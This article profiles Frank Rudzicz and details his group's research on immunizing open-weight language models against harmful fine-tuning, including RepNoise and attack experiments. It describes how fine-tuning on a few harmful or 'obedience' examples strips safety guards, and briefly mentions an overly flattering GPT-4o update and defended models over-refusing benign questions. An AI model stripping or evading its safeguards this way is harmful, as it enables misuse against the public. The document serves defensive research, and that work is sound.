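# Frank Rudzicz on defending open models against harmful fine-tuning

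## Frank Rudzicz's research and the problem of harmful fine-tuning

Frank Rudzicz is a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He has spent most of his career on speech, language and health. Since 2024 he has also worked on AI safety with Domenic Rosati, Hassan Sajjad and others. A developer can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can remove the refusals by training it further. Researchers call this a harmful fine-tuning attack. The group tries to change models before release so that the attack fails or requires too many resources, an approach it calls immunization. Its 2024 method, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. In 2026 the group proved that attackers can undo a broad class of such defences.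 Rosati is the first author of most of the group's papers on this problem.

### Speech, dementia and brain signals

Rudzicz turned to health during his doctorate at the University of Toronto, when his advisers steered him towards speech recognition for people with cerebral palsy, according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie’s new Killam Memorial Chair plans to put AI to work* (2025). He studied dysarthria, a group of conditions that limit control of the speech muscles. People with dysarthria generally choose the right words in the right order, but listeners struggle to understand them, and ordinary speech-recognition software can be useless to them. In *Production knowledge in the recognition of dysarthric speech*, Rudzicz (2011) tried to improve the software by giving it information about mouth movements as well as sound.

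For that he needed recordings of both, so he and his colleagues recorded the TORGO database between 2008 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto's *The TORGO Database*, small coils sat on the speaker's tongue, lips and jaw inside an electromagnetic field, and a machine tracked them in three dimensions while two microphones recorded the sound. The speakers read nonsense syllables, single words and sentences from a screen, and described pictures in their own words. The database page lists eight people with dysarthria, caused by cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and seven without it. (*The TORGO database of acoustic and articulatory speech from speakers with dysarthria* (Rudzicz, Namasivayam and Wolff, 2011) gives an earlier count of seven people with speech impediments.) In the thesis, statistical models that included the positions of the tongue and lips outperformed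 the alternatives.

He later studied what speech reveals about the brain. In *Linguistic Features Identify Alzheimer’s Disease in Narrative Speech*, Fraser, Meltzer and Rudzicz (2016) tested whether software could recognise the disease from a short spoken description of a picture. They used 240 descriptions from 167 patients diagnosed with "possible" or "probable" Alzheimer's, along with descriptions from 97 healthy people, all taken from DementiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. The descriptions averaged a little over 100 words, and the software measured 370 features of each recording and its transcript. Using 35 of those features, it told the two groups apart with an accuracy of about 82 percent at best, as Psychiatric News reported in *Automated Speech Analysis May Identify People With Alzheimer’s Disease*. Because the patients already had a diagnosis, the study did not show how well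 the method would identify people whose symptoms nobody had noticed yet.

Rudzicz and his students built a company, Winterlight Labs, on the idea. It spun out of the University of Toronto in 2015 with a test that replaced a 15-minute paper assessment with a 40-second recording made over the web or telephone. The software drew more than 1,000 measurements from the recording. Cambridge Cognition (2023), a British maker of digital tests of brain health, announced in January 2023 that it had bought the company. The price was £7.0 million, with £3.0 million in cash and the rest in shares, according to Alliance News' *Cambridge Cognition acquires Winterlight Labs for GBP7.0 million* (2023).

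*BENDR* (Kostas, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, 2021) is close in technique to Rudzicz's later safety work. It applies a method from language modelling to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Labelled EEG data are scarce, and a model that works on one person or machine often fails on the next, so BENDR first learns from large amounts of unlabelled EEG. Its first stage compresses the raw signal into a sequence of vectors, and its second, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), turns that sequence into one suited to a particular task. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) explains that other researchers can then fine-tune the model for their own classification tasks. People adapt language models in the same way, and harmful fine-tuning attacks exploit how few resources this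 step requires.

### Dalhousie and the Atlantic AI Institute

Rudzicz moved to Dalhousie University in 2023. He told the university that Nova Scotia's small size gave it "more of an opportunity to get things done". In Ontario, he said, data from family doctors and hospitals often sit in separate systems, which makes it hard to predict patients' long-term outcomes, whereas Nova Scotia had a chance to connect those systems. In March 2025 Dalhousie made him a Killam Memorial Chair, a post it reserves for a few leading researchers. The appointment came with a plan for an AI research hub with ties to the province's health system, according to the Atlantic AI Institute's *Frank Rudzicz named Killam Memorial Chair in AI and Health* (2025).

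Rudzicz's own page lists him as a professor at Dalhousie, Vector Institute faculty member, Killam Memorial Chair, director of the Atlantic AI Institute and Canada CIFAR Chair in AI, a position under Canada's national AI strategy. His 2026 grants cover both sides of his work. OpenAI is funding a project on mental-health support by language models, and Amazon has awarded $257,710 for "Representation Immunization on Trainium", a project to scale up the group's defences on Amazon's own AI chips. He has also worked on governance, as the first chair of the Standards Council of Canada's subcommittee on AI, according to the innovation centre MaRS's profile *Frank Rudzicz*.

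The Atlantic AI Institute opened in August 2026. At its launch, Rudzicz asked whether Atlantic Canada would "merely adopt systems and decisions developed elsewhere" or help design, evaluate and govern them, according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie launches Atlantic AI Institute to help shape responsible AI* (2026). The institute builds on an earlier one for big data analytics, which Stan Matwin led from 2013. It started with about 50 core members from ten faculties and units, who have links to more than 100 students and postdoctoral researchers. Besides research, it plans courses, including short ones for people already working, and projects with industry and government.

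### Open weights, fine-tuning and safety guards

A region, hospital or company that wants to adapt a language model built elsewhere often fine-tunes it. This can be dangerous, partly because of where a model's good behaviour is stored.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly simple program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of writing, and the model learns grammar and facts from it along with a good deal of harmful material. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and this trained refusal is a safety guard. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and users send in their questions, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and change it.

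Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a request and a good answer. For each pair, the computer measures how improbable the model finds the given answer. This measure is the error, or loss. The computer then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way. In symbols, one step is

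θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After enough steps the model gives answers like those in the examples.

This rule works the same way whether or not the examples are harmless. The safety guard consists of particular values of the same parameters the rule changes, rather than a separate filter. If the examples show a model complying with requests it used to refuse, each training step makes compliance more likely and refusal less likely. The model may already have learned the information needed for a dangerous answer in its first round of training.

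In 2023 researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on harmful examples. Ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to make it comply with a wide range of harmful requests, according to their summary in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Ten were also enough for Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Both models are now outdated, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of attacking current ones. A more lasting finding is that the fine-tuned models answered requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although none of the ten examples covered those tasks. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed the safeguards on harmful behaviour already in the models, rather than adding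 new harmful behaviour.

They also tried examples that contained no explicit harm and were written only to make the model more obliging. Moderation tools did not flag these, and between 10 and 100 of them again made the model answer a broad range of harmful requests. Even benign training sets weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a customer could do the damage by accident. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service therefore cannot rely on screening the data for harmful content, though it can still watch how customers use the resulting model and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, because the attacker trains it on a private machine. Any technical protection must already be in the parameters, and the group's four conditions for immunization set out what that protection must achieve.

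### Editing facts and reading the results

Rudzicz, Rosati and Sajjad worked together on a related problem in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, February 2024). The paper studies methods that change a single fact inside a model without retraining all of it, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Both these methods and immunization raise the questions of whether a targeted change has really taken hold and what else it has broken.

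Researchers had previously answered both questions by checking the next few words a model produced after a prompt. If the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", the edit counted as a success. But people use language models to write paragraphs, and a model can get the next word right and then contradict itself two sentences later. The group therefore had each edited model write two short articles, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely related, such as the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. A good edit should show up in the first article, leave other facts unchanged and cause no contradictions within or between the articles.

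The group first had people rate the articles. For each of 12 edits, it collected a pair of articles from each of three sources: an unedited Llama 2 model, the same model after an edit with a method called ROME, and the researchers themselves, who wrote as though the new fact were true. Eight computer science students each rated nine of these pairs on nine questions, using a seven-point scale, which gave 648 ratings. The human-written articles received the highest ratings. The unedited model scored higher than the edited one on almost everything except staying on topic and stating the new fact.

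The raters did not agree very well, scoring 0.348 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the group repeated the survey with new participants. In a second exercise, four of the researchers marked whether an article supported or contradicted a given claim. Their agreement was higher, at about 0.65, and like the survey, the exercise found that ROME's articles supported fewer true facts than the unedited model's.

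The 648 human ratings were too few to train an automatic judge, so the group had GPT-4 fill in the same survey for other articles. The group then trained a smaller model on the resulting 7,164 ratings and checked it against the human ratings. For the main comparison, the group added the human ratings to the training data. The table gives the average automatic scores, out of 7, for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

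| Method | How it makes the edit | States the new fact | Keeps other facts | Two articles agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| IKE | puts the new fact in the prompt | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| MEND | uses a second network to compute the change | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| FT | fine-tunes within limits | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| ROME | rewrites selected parameters | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | rewrites parameters, for many facts at once | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

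ROME and MEMIT were the best at inserting the new fact but also the most likely to change other facts, a side effect that Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. After a MEMIT edit meant only to change the writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model described him as a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another edited model credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. However, scores vary widely between articles, and even the unedited model scored only 3.5 for accuracy. Limited fine-tuning did almost as badly as ROME on Llama 2, but on GPT-J, an older model, it stayed close to the unedited score while ROME fell well below it.

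The older short tests would have detected little of this, because their scores had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.05) with how accurate an edited model stayed on other facts.

Studies from 2025 were even more critical of model editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, against about 96% in earlier reports. A major reason for the gap was that the earlier tests had fed models the correct words while they were answering. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the success rate was only about 10%. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English, and the edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Across nine editing methods on Llama 3, this kind of error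 occurred in 67% to 77% of cases on one dataset but only 4% to 8% on another, so how badly editing fails depends a good deal on which facts the test uses.

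## Immunization: why open models need a defence and what counts as one

Rudzicz and his co-authors tried to work out what makes a defence successful before building their own. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier researchers had described the attack and proposed a few defences without defining success. A defence could therefore look effective even if it ruined the model or worked only against the examples used to build it.

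### The vulnerability argument

The authors base their case for a defence on what they call the vulnerability argument. They argue that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if someone can easily remove its safety guards, no matter how safely it behaves as released. The argument depends on three claims: that we should judge a released model by what people can turn it into, that removing the guards is easy, and that some people want to remove them.

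Judging a model by what fine-tuning can turn it into makes most sense for open weights. If a company keeps a model on its own computers and offers no fine-tuning, people use the model it tested. Once it publishes the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model into a version the company never tested. The same is true of a closed model that someone steals, or that customers can fine-tune through a paid service.

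The evidence that guards are easy to remove is strong. Besides the ten-example attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, the authors cite researchers who spent less than $200 fine-tuning Llama 2 models and brought their refusal rates close to zero. Others removed GPT-4's guards through its fine-tuning service with as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones. Later open models have the same weakness. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and tampered with all of them.

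There is some evidence that people want such models. In February 2024 the authors searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found 267 language models for the word "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the site had about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. These counts are weaker evidence of crime, because people make many of the models for fiction, role-play or research, and the 2024 search found none explicitly trained for fraud or other criminal activity. Five of the seven examples the authors describe in detail started from models with no safety training, so immunizing guarded models would not have prevented them.

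The evidence of serious harm is clearer for image generators. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Rudzicz, report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The three claims still don't fully support the phrase "fundamentally unsafe". A model without guards is only as dangerous as its knowledge and abilities allow, and attackers may be able to get some of what it offers elsewhere. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The argument does show that we can learn little from a safety test of the released copy about what an attacker could do with an altered one.

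### Large budgets and disputed harms

The authors accept that an attacker who can afford to train a capable model from scratch does not need to compromise someone else's. They assume that training from scratch will stay too expensive for most attackers, and leave the few who can afford it to compute governance, meaning rules and monitoring for the computing power that large training runs require.

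On the AI safety forum LessWrong, where he posts as domenicrosati, Rosati called the question of attack budgets critical and admitted that the group had so far tested only "baby" sized attacks. He wrote that large organisations "would just not be impacted by defences of this nature", but he still saw value in stopping everyone who could not afford to train a model from scratch. He imagined a future in which a leading model costs billions or even trillions of dollars to train and governments can trace anyone attempting it. A defence that cost almost as much to break would then be very useful, because attackers could not break it cheaply or train their own model in secret.

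That scenario needs much stronger defences than exist now. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A new model costs far more, and many attackers could afford something in between.

Another objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm. The authors concede that any definition may protect some groups at the expense of others, and that their approach needs some consensus. Their framework lets the defender choose the examples of harmful behaviour and the level of harm to tolerate. The conditions can then be used without settling the dispute, but the developer gets a good deal of power. A novelist who wants violent dialogue may disagree with the developer's choice, and a successful defence would make that choice hard to reverse.

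The same framework could apply to material that nobody considers harmful in itself. The authors treat their problem as one case of domain authorization, which means controlling the subjects or tasks for which people can use a model. Ordinary refusals are meant to do this while the model is in use. *Training-time* domain authorization is meant to make training the model for a chosen domain impossible, difficult or expensive. The authors suggest that future work could cover health, legal, financial and military uses, where a developer might want to restrict training because the risks are high.

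### The attacker

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes an attacker who starts with a guarded model and wants it to do something harmful, either by removing the guards or by teaching it a new task. The attacker has enough harmful examples for this and can afford a limited number of training steps, T. In symbols, the attacker looks for

θ[t*] = argmin over θ[t], with t ≤ T, of E_{(X,Y)∼D_harmful} L(M_θ[t](X), Y)

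D_harmful is the set of harmful examples, X is a request, Y is the answer the attacker wants, and M_θ[t] is the model after t steps. E means the average over the examples. The formula describes ordinary fine-tuning, in which the attacker keeps the version of the model with the lowest average error on harmful answers.

With a fine-tuning service, the attacker can only submit data, and the company runs the training. With open or stolen weights, the attacker can also change the model's structure, the loss or the way it generates text. The group focuses on the case where the defender has no control after release.

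Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past the guards while the model is in use. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model also doesn't need to hide the change, unlike a backdoor attacker, who plants a trigger before release and has to keep the developer from finding it. The framework covers only training on example answers. It leaves out model editing and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or preferences, although its authors knew of attackers who had removed guards by reversing the preferences used in safety training.

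### The four conditions

The group calls a model immunized against a set of harmful examples if it meets four conditions. Below, M_t is the original model after t steps of training, and M*_t is the immunized model after t steps.

**Resistance** concerns how harmful the model becomes under attack. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, such as the score from a classifier that detects toxic text, and a maximum acceptable value, φ. Under strong resistance the model never crosses that threshold, however long the attacker trains:

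f(M*_t, D_harmful) ≤ φ for every t

Under weak resistance, the model may eventually cross the threshold φ, but only after the attacker's budget has run out. The defender therefore tries to maximise the number of steps t for which f(M*_t, D_harmful) ≤ φ. Both versions of resistance assume that the model starts below the threshold, so immunization can preserve good behaviour but does not create it.

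**Stability** means that the immunized model is about as good at ordinary tasks as the original. With g as a measure of ability and D_ref as a set of ordinary test material, the condition before any further training is

g(M*_0, D_ref) ≈ g(M_0, D_ref)

**Generalization** is necessary because the defender will rarely have the attacker's data. A defence built with one set of harmful examples, D_harm, should also resist an attack that uses a set with no examples in common, D′_harm. If both sets contain the same kind of material, such as toxic text, this is in-domain generalization. Cross-domain generalization is harder because a defence built from toxic text, for example, would also have to stop an attacker who trains the model to answer dangerous questions. The authors leave open how much of this anyone can realistically expect.

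**Trainability** means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. For a harmless dataset D_ok, the two models should reach similar performance after t₁ and t₂ steps:

g(M*_t₁, D_ok) ≈ g(M_t₂, D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where ε is the small difference that the defender will tolerate.

The authors call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. But many people choose open models because they can adapt them. A hospital that cannot train a model on its own notes has an innocent reason to break the defence or use a model without one. The authors expect strong social pressure to do this, and once someone has published a way round the defence for harmless purposes, attackers can use it too. This is partly why they prefer "immunization" to "self-destruction", the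 image behind Henderson and colleagues' earlier defence, self-destructing models. Some defenders will want a model that people can still train for harmless ends and that keeps working after an attempted attack.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer measures harmfulness from 0 to 1, sets the threshold at 0.3 and expects attackers to have enough compute for 1,000 training steps. The original model scores 62 out of 100 on a test of general ability and needs 400 steps to learn a harmless new task. The developer builds three defended versions, all using examples of toxic text, and attacks each one twice, once with new toxic text and once with answers to dangerous questions.

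| Model | Toxic-text attack crosses 0.3 | Dangerous-question attack crosses 0.3 | General ability | Steps to learn the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | never | 61 | 5,000 |
| B | at step 1,400 | at step 90 | 62 | 420 |
| C | never | never | 27 | never learns it |

Model A has strong resistance, stability and both kinds of generalization, but it lacks trainability. It might suit a developer whose users only want to run the model as it is. Model B has stability, trainability, in-domain generalization and weak resistance to toxic-text attacks. Its defence does not generalize to dangerous questions, where an attacker succeeds with less than a tenth of the budget. Model C looks as safe as model A if the developer checks only harmfulness, but it has lost more than half of its general ability. It may be harmless only because it can no longer answer anything usefully.

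If attackers could run 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, model B would no longer have weak resistance, even though the model itself had not changed. No experiment can establish "never", because every test has to stop somewhere. The number of steps is also only a rough measure of an attacker's effort, since an attacker can raise the learning rate or put more examples into each step.

### Testing a defence

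The researchers tested their conditions on a small scale with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to dangerous questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The average before any attack was 1.22, which became the threshold. Their simple defence trained the model to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. They then attacked the model by training it for 75 steps on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and tested it on 80 others.

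After the attack the average rating was still 1.22, but by step 50 the answers had degenerated into strings of disconnected words, and the model could not learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. It had seemed stable before the attack, when its error on 100 samples of ordinary text was close to the original model's. Higher learning rates still produced harmful behaviour. The authors concluded that the experiment was too weak to show even weak resistance, and offered it only as an illustration of how to measure the conditions.

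Following their guidelines would expose many of these problems. Researchers should attack a defended model with as much data and as many passes through the data as possible, using learning rates that range from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. They should also test attacks that someone who knows how the defence works would use. If a defence assumes that the attacker follows the gradient, they might try Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

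The authors recommend setting the threshold at the harmfulness of the original guarded model before any attack. A weaker standard would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The authors accept this as an early research goal on difficult datasets but would not call it a defence. They also prefer harm measures that other researchers have validated for the particular kind of harm, though their own GPT-4 rating had not been validated in this way.

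To check stability, the authors advise using standard tests of ability and making sure that the defence has not made the model easier to jailbreak. To test generalization, a researcher can leave one kind of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defence data and then attack the model with it. A fair test of trainability needs a task that the model does badly at first, since otherwise there is little improvement to measure. Collecting harmful examples for this work is itself risky, so they suggest keeping some datasets private or using harmless toy tasks instead.

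Ideally, they want a mathematical guarantee, such as a minimum number of examples that an attacker needs to undo the defence. For strong resistance, they point to cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. The group first seriously applied the four conditions to RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in May 2024 in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*.

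Not all researchers have adopted this definition. In 2025, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* still described the precise definition of an immunized model as unclear, and proposed one based on the curvature of the loss. The condition number compares the steepest curvature with the shallowest. When it is large, training takes longer, because a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes very slow progress in the shallow ones. This definition gives developers a specific property to aim for, whereas the four conditions describe only the result. Although the method also worked in experiments on deep networks, the theory covers linear models, which are far simpler than language models.

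### Rudzicz's position on open-weight models

Rudzicz does not appear to have made any public statement of his own about open-weight models. In a March 2025 interview with Dalhousie University, he acknowledged the need for caution about AI in general but focused on its benefits, especially in health care. Dalhousie's account of his remarks at the launch of the Atlantic AI Institute does not mention open weights either.

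Rudzicz comes closest to stating a position in the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues, which he co-authored with 21 others, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face. With that many authors, the paper shows what he was willing to endorse but not what he would emphasise himself.

The paper states that a good future with AI "will involve a balance of proprietary and open-weight model development". Open models spread access and power more widely and let outsiders study them. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The authors think that releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

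They worry most about the loss of control after release. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

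The authors are less hopeful about tamper resistance, their term for what the group calls resistance, than many researchers who introduce new defences. Those researchers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The authors also state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only make the attack more burdensome. That leaves what the group calls weak resistance as the realistic goal.

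They list 16 open research problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. One of the more promising approaches is to filter dangerous material out of the data before a model first learns from it. This has worked fairly well for technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and in one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse. Even a model that has never learned the biology can answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Another proposal is to edit false beliefs about dangerous procedures into a model, but the authors expect side effects to be a problem, much as Rudzicz's group found when it tested model editing.

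They also want developers to attack their own models before release and publish the results. Among ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, six had documents that at least briefly mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model against harmful fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but the authors think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. Amazon's grant to Rudzicz, which he lists under a title ending in "Scalable Noising & Weight-Locking", is a modest exception.

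## RepNoise: removing harmful information from a model's representations

RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove harmful information from a model's representations, so that an attacker who strips away the model's refusals finds little to recover. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues took this approach in *Representation Noising* (2024) because earlier studies had found that popular safety training teaches a model to bypass its harmful abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning in general seemed to add only a thin "wrapper" to what a model could already do. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes the efficiency of harmful fine-tuning to the fact that an attacker only has to remove the wrapper.

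### What a representation reveals

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The Llama 2 model that the group used most has 32. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the activations for a given text are the model's representation of it.

The authors measure what a representation reveals using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone picks one of eight requests at random. Working out which one takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits of information. If the model's activations narrow the choice to two requests, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the activations carried two bits. If they looked the same for all eight requests, they would carry none. In symbols,

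I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where X is the input, Z is its representation, H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand and H(X|Z) is what remains once Z is known.

The model computes its answer from the representation, so the answer can't contain more information about the request than the representation does. If a model's activations were identical for every dangerous question, it could not give a useful answer to any particular one.

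### Making the harmful model hard to reach

This explains why such a model would be harmless on release, but not why it would be hard to retrain. For that, the authors adapt a formula by Achille and colleagues, who had studied how likely training is to carry a model from one task to another. In simplified form, the probability of getting from the released parameters θ₀ to harmful parameters θ* is

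p(θ₀ → θ*) ≈ e^(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ e^(−∫∇L(θ_t) dt) dw(t)

where L is the error on harmful examples. The part before the multiplication sign, called the static potential, compares the error at the start and the end. The rest, called reachability, adds up the possible training paths w(t) between the two, and paths with large gradients count for less.

The defender wants this probability to be as small as possible. The authors argue that raising the model's error on harmful text moves the starting point further from the attacker's goal and makes the gradients along the way larger. They then use a theorem from other researchers that links higher error to lower mutual information between the representations and the correct answers (here, the harmful ones). Since the answers depend on the input only through the representations, removing information about harmful inputs from the representations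 should have the same effect. The authors conclude that an attacker is least likely to reach a harmful model from the parameters with the lowest I(X;Z) on harmful text.

The derivation has weak points. It leaves out the randomness of training and sets the divergence of the gradients to zero, which Rosati and colleagues call a strong assumption. The static potential also seems to work against their argument, because in the formula as printed, a higher starting error L(θ₀) makes that factor larger and the harmful model easier to reach. If so, the argument depends entirely on reachability. In their conference slides, they acknowledge that RepNoise does not minimise the probability optimally and that their understanding of training dynamics is "still very limited". The theory gives a reason to try RepNoise, but experiments have to provide the evidence that it works.

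### The three parts of the loss

RepNoise is itself a form of fine-tuning, which the developer carries out before release. It needs pairs of examples: a dangerous question with a harmful answer, and the same question with a refusal or other safe answer. Training minimises

ℓ = ℓ_stability + β ℓ_noise − α log ℓ_ascent

where α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

**The stability term** is the ordinary error on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's harmless behaviour.

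**The ascent term** is the error on the harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. The group calculates this error at every layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations, as though the model ended there, and takes the average. The formula uses the logarithm of the error because the error itself can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms.

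**The noise term** measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Nobody can write down the true distribution of harmful activations, so the group estimates the distance from samples, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its usual squared form, this is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(a, n)

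where a and a′ are samples of harmful activations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and k is a similarity score close to 1 for nearly identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. If the activations have the same distribution as the noise, the three averages cancel out. If the activations resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, the result is positive, and training can reduce it by gradient descent.

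At each training step, RepNoise runs a batch of harmful text through the model and records each layer's activations just before the model adds them to the layer's input, because after that addition the activations of neighbouring layers look very similar. It then draws fresh noise for each layer, calculates the MMD, averages it across layers and updates the parameters using the whole loss.

Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so the group leaves the question out of the ascent and noise terms. The model still has to understand a dangerous question to refuse it.

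For the main experiments, the group set α to 1 and β to 0.001 and made one training pass over 10,000 pairs. This took just under two hours on four GPUs, which cost about 2.80 Canadian dollars to rent. The main attack took 26 minutes and cost at most half as much.

### Resistance

The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public dataset of about 334,000 questions and answers that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones cover 14 types of harm, such as violence and animal abuse. To measure the effect of an attack, the group trained a small classifier on BeaverTails to rate answers from 0 to 1. A model's harmfulness score is the average rating of its answers to questions that the attacker did not train on. The scores correlated fairly well (0.77) with those of a GPT-4 judge.

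A 100-example attack modelled on earlier research barely affected Llama-2-7b-chat, raising its score from 0.04 to 0.06. The group therefore used 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
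| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

RepNoise prevented most of the damage in all six attacks, though it did not quite stay within the group's recommended threshold, the original model's score of 0.05. The table shows the best case for the defender, because the group used the same examples for the defence and the attack. But when the group defended with 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores were no higher than 0.12.

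Both added terms were necessary. Without the noise term, the strongest attack in the table raised the score to 0.71. Without the ascent term, even the weakest attack raised it to 0.77, well above the undefended model's 0.47. The authors think noise alone may strip irrelevant detail from the representations and so make the harmful task easier to learn.

The group also tried two attacks that use no explicitly harmful examples, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. After training on ten examples of absolute obedience, the undefended model's rating rose from 1.02 to 4.2 and RepNoise's from 1.03 to 3.4. After training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, the undefended model reached 1.68 and RepNoise 2.13. The group counts both as successful defences, which is generous because RepNoise gave only modest protection against the obedience attack and did slightly worse than no defence on the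 ordinary instructions.

### Stability and trainability

RepNoise had little effect on the model's scores on standard tests of ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. The group found no significant change in demographic bias or in how easily jailbreaks worked.

The defended model was, however, more cautious than the original about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. In a test, the original fully answered 88% of these questions and the defended model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model answers but also objects. MMLU would not detect this change, but users would probably notice it.

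To test trainability, the group trained the defended model to turn descriptions of restaurants, video games or the weather into structured data. It learned these tasks about as well as the original model did, but the group's earlier, simpler defence had failed on the video-game task.

### Generalization

The group also left one type of harm at a time out of the defence and then attacked the model with 1,000 examples of that type. The five types were crime, privacy violations, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit material. RepNoise's score never exceeded 0.14, while the undefended model reached between 0.74 and 0.80 at the highest learning rate.

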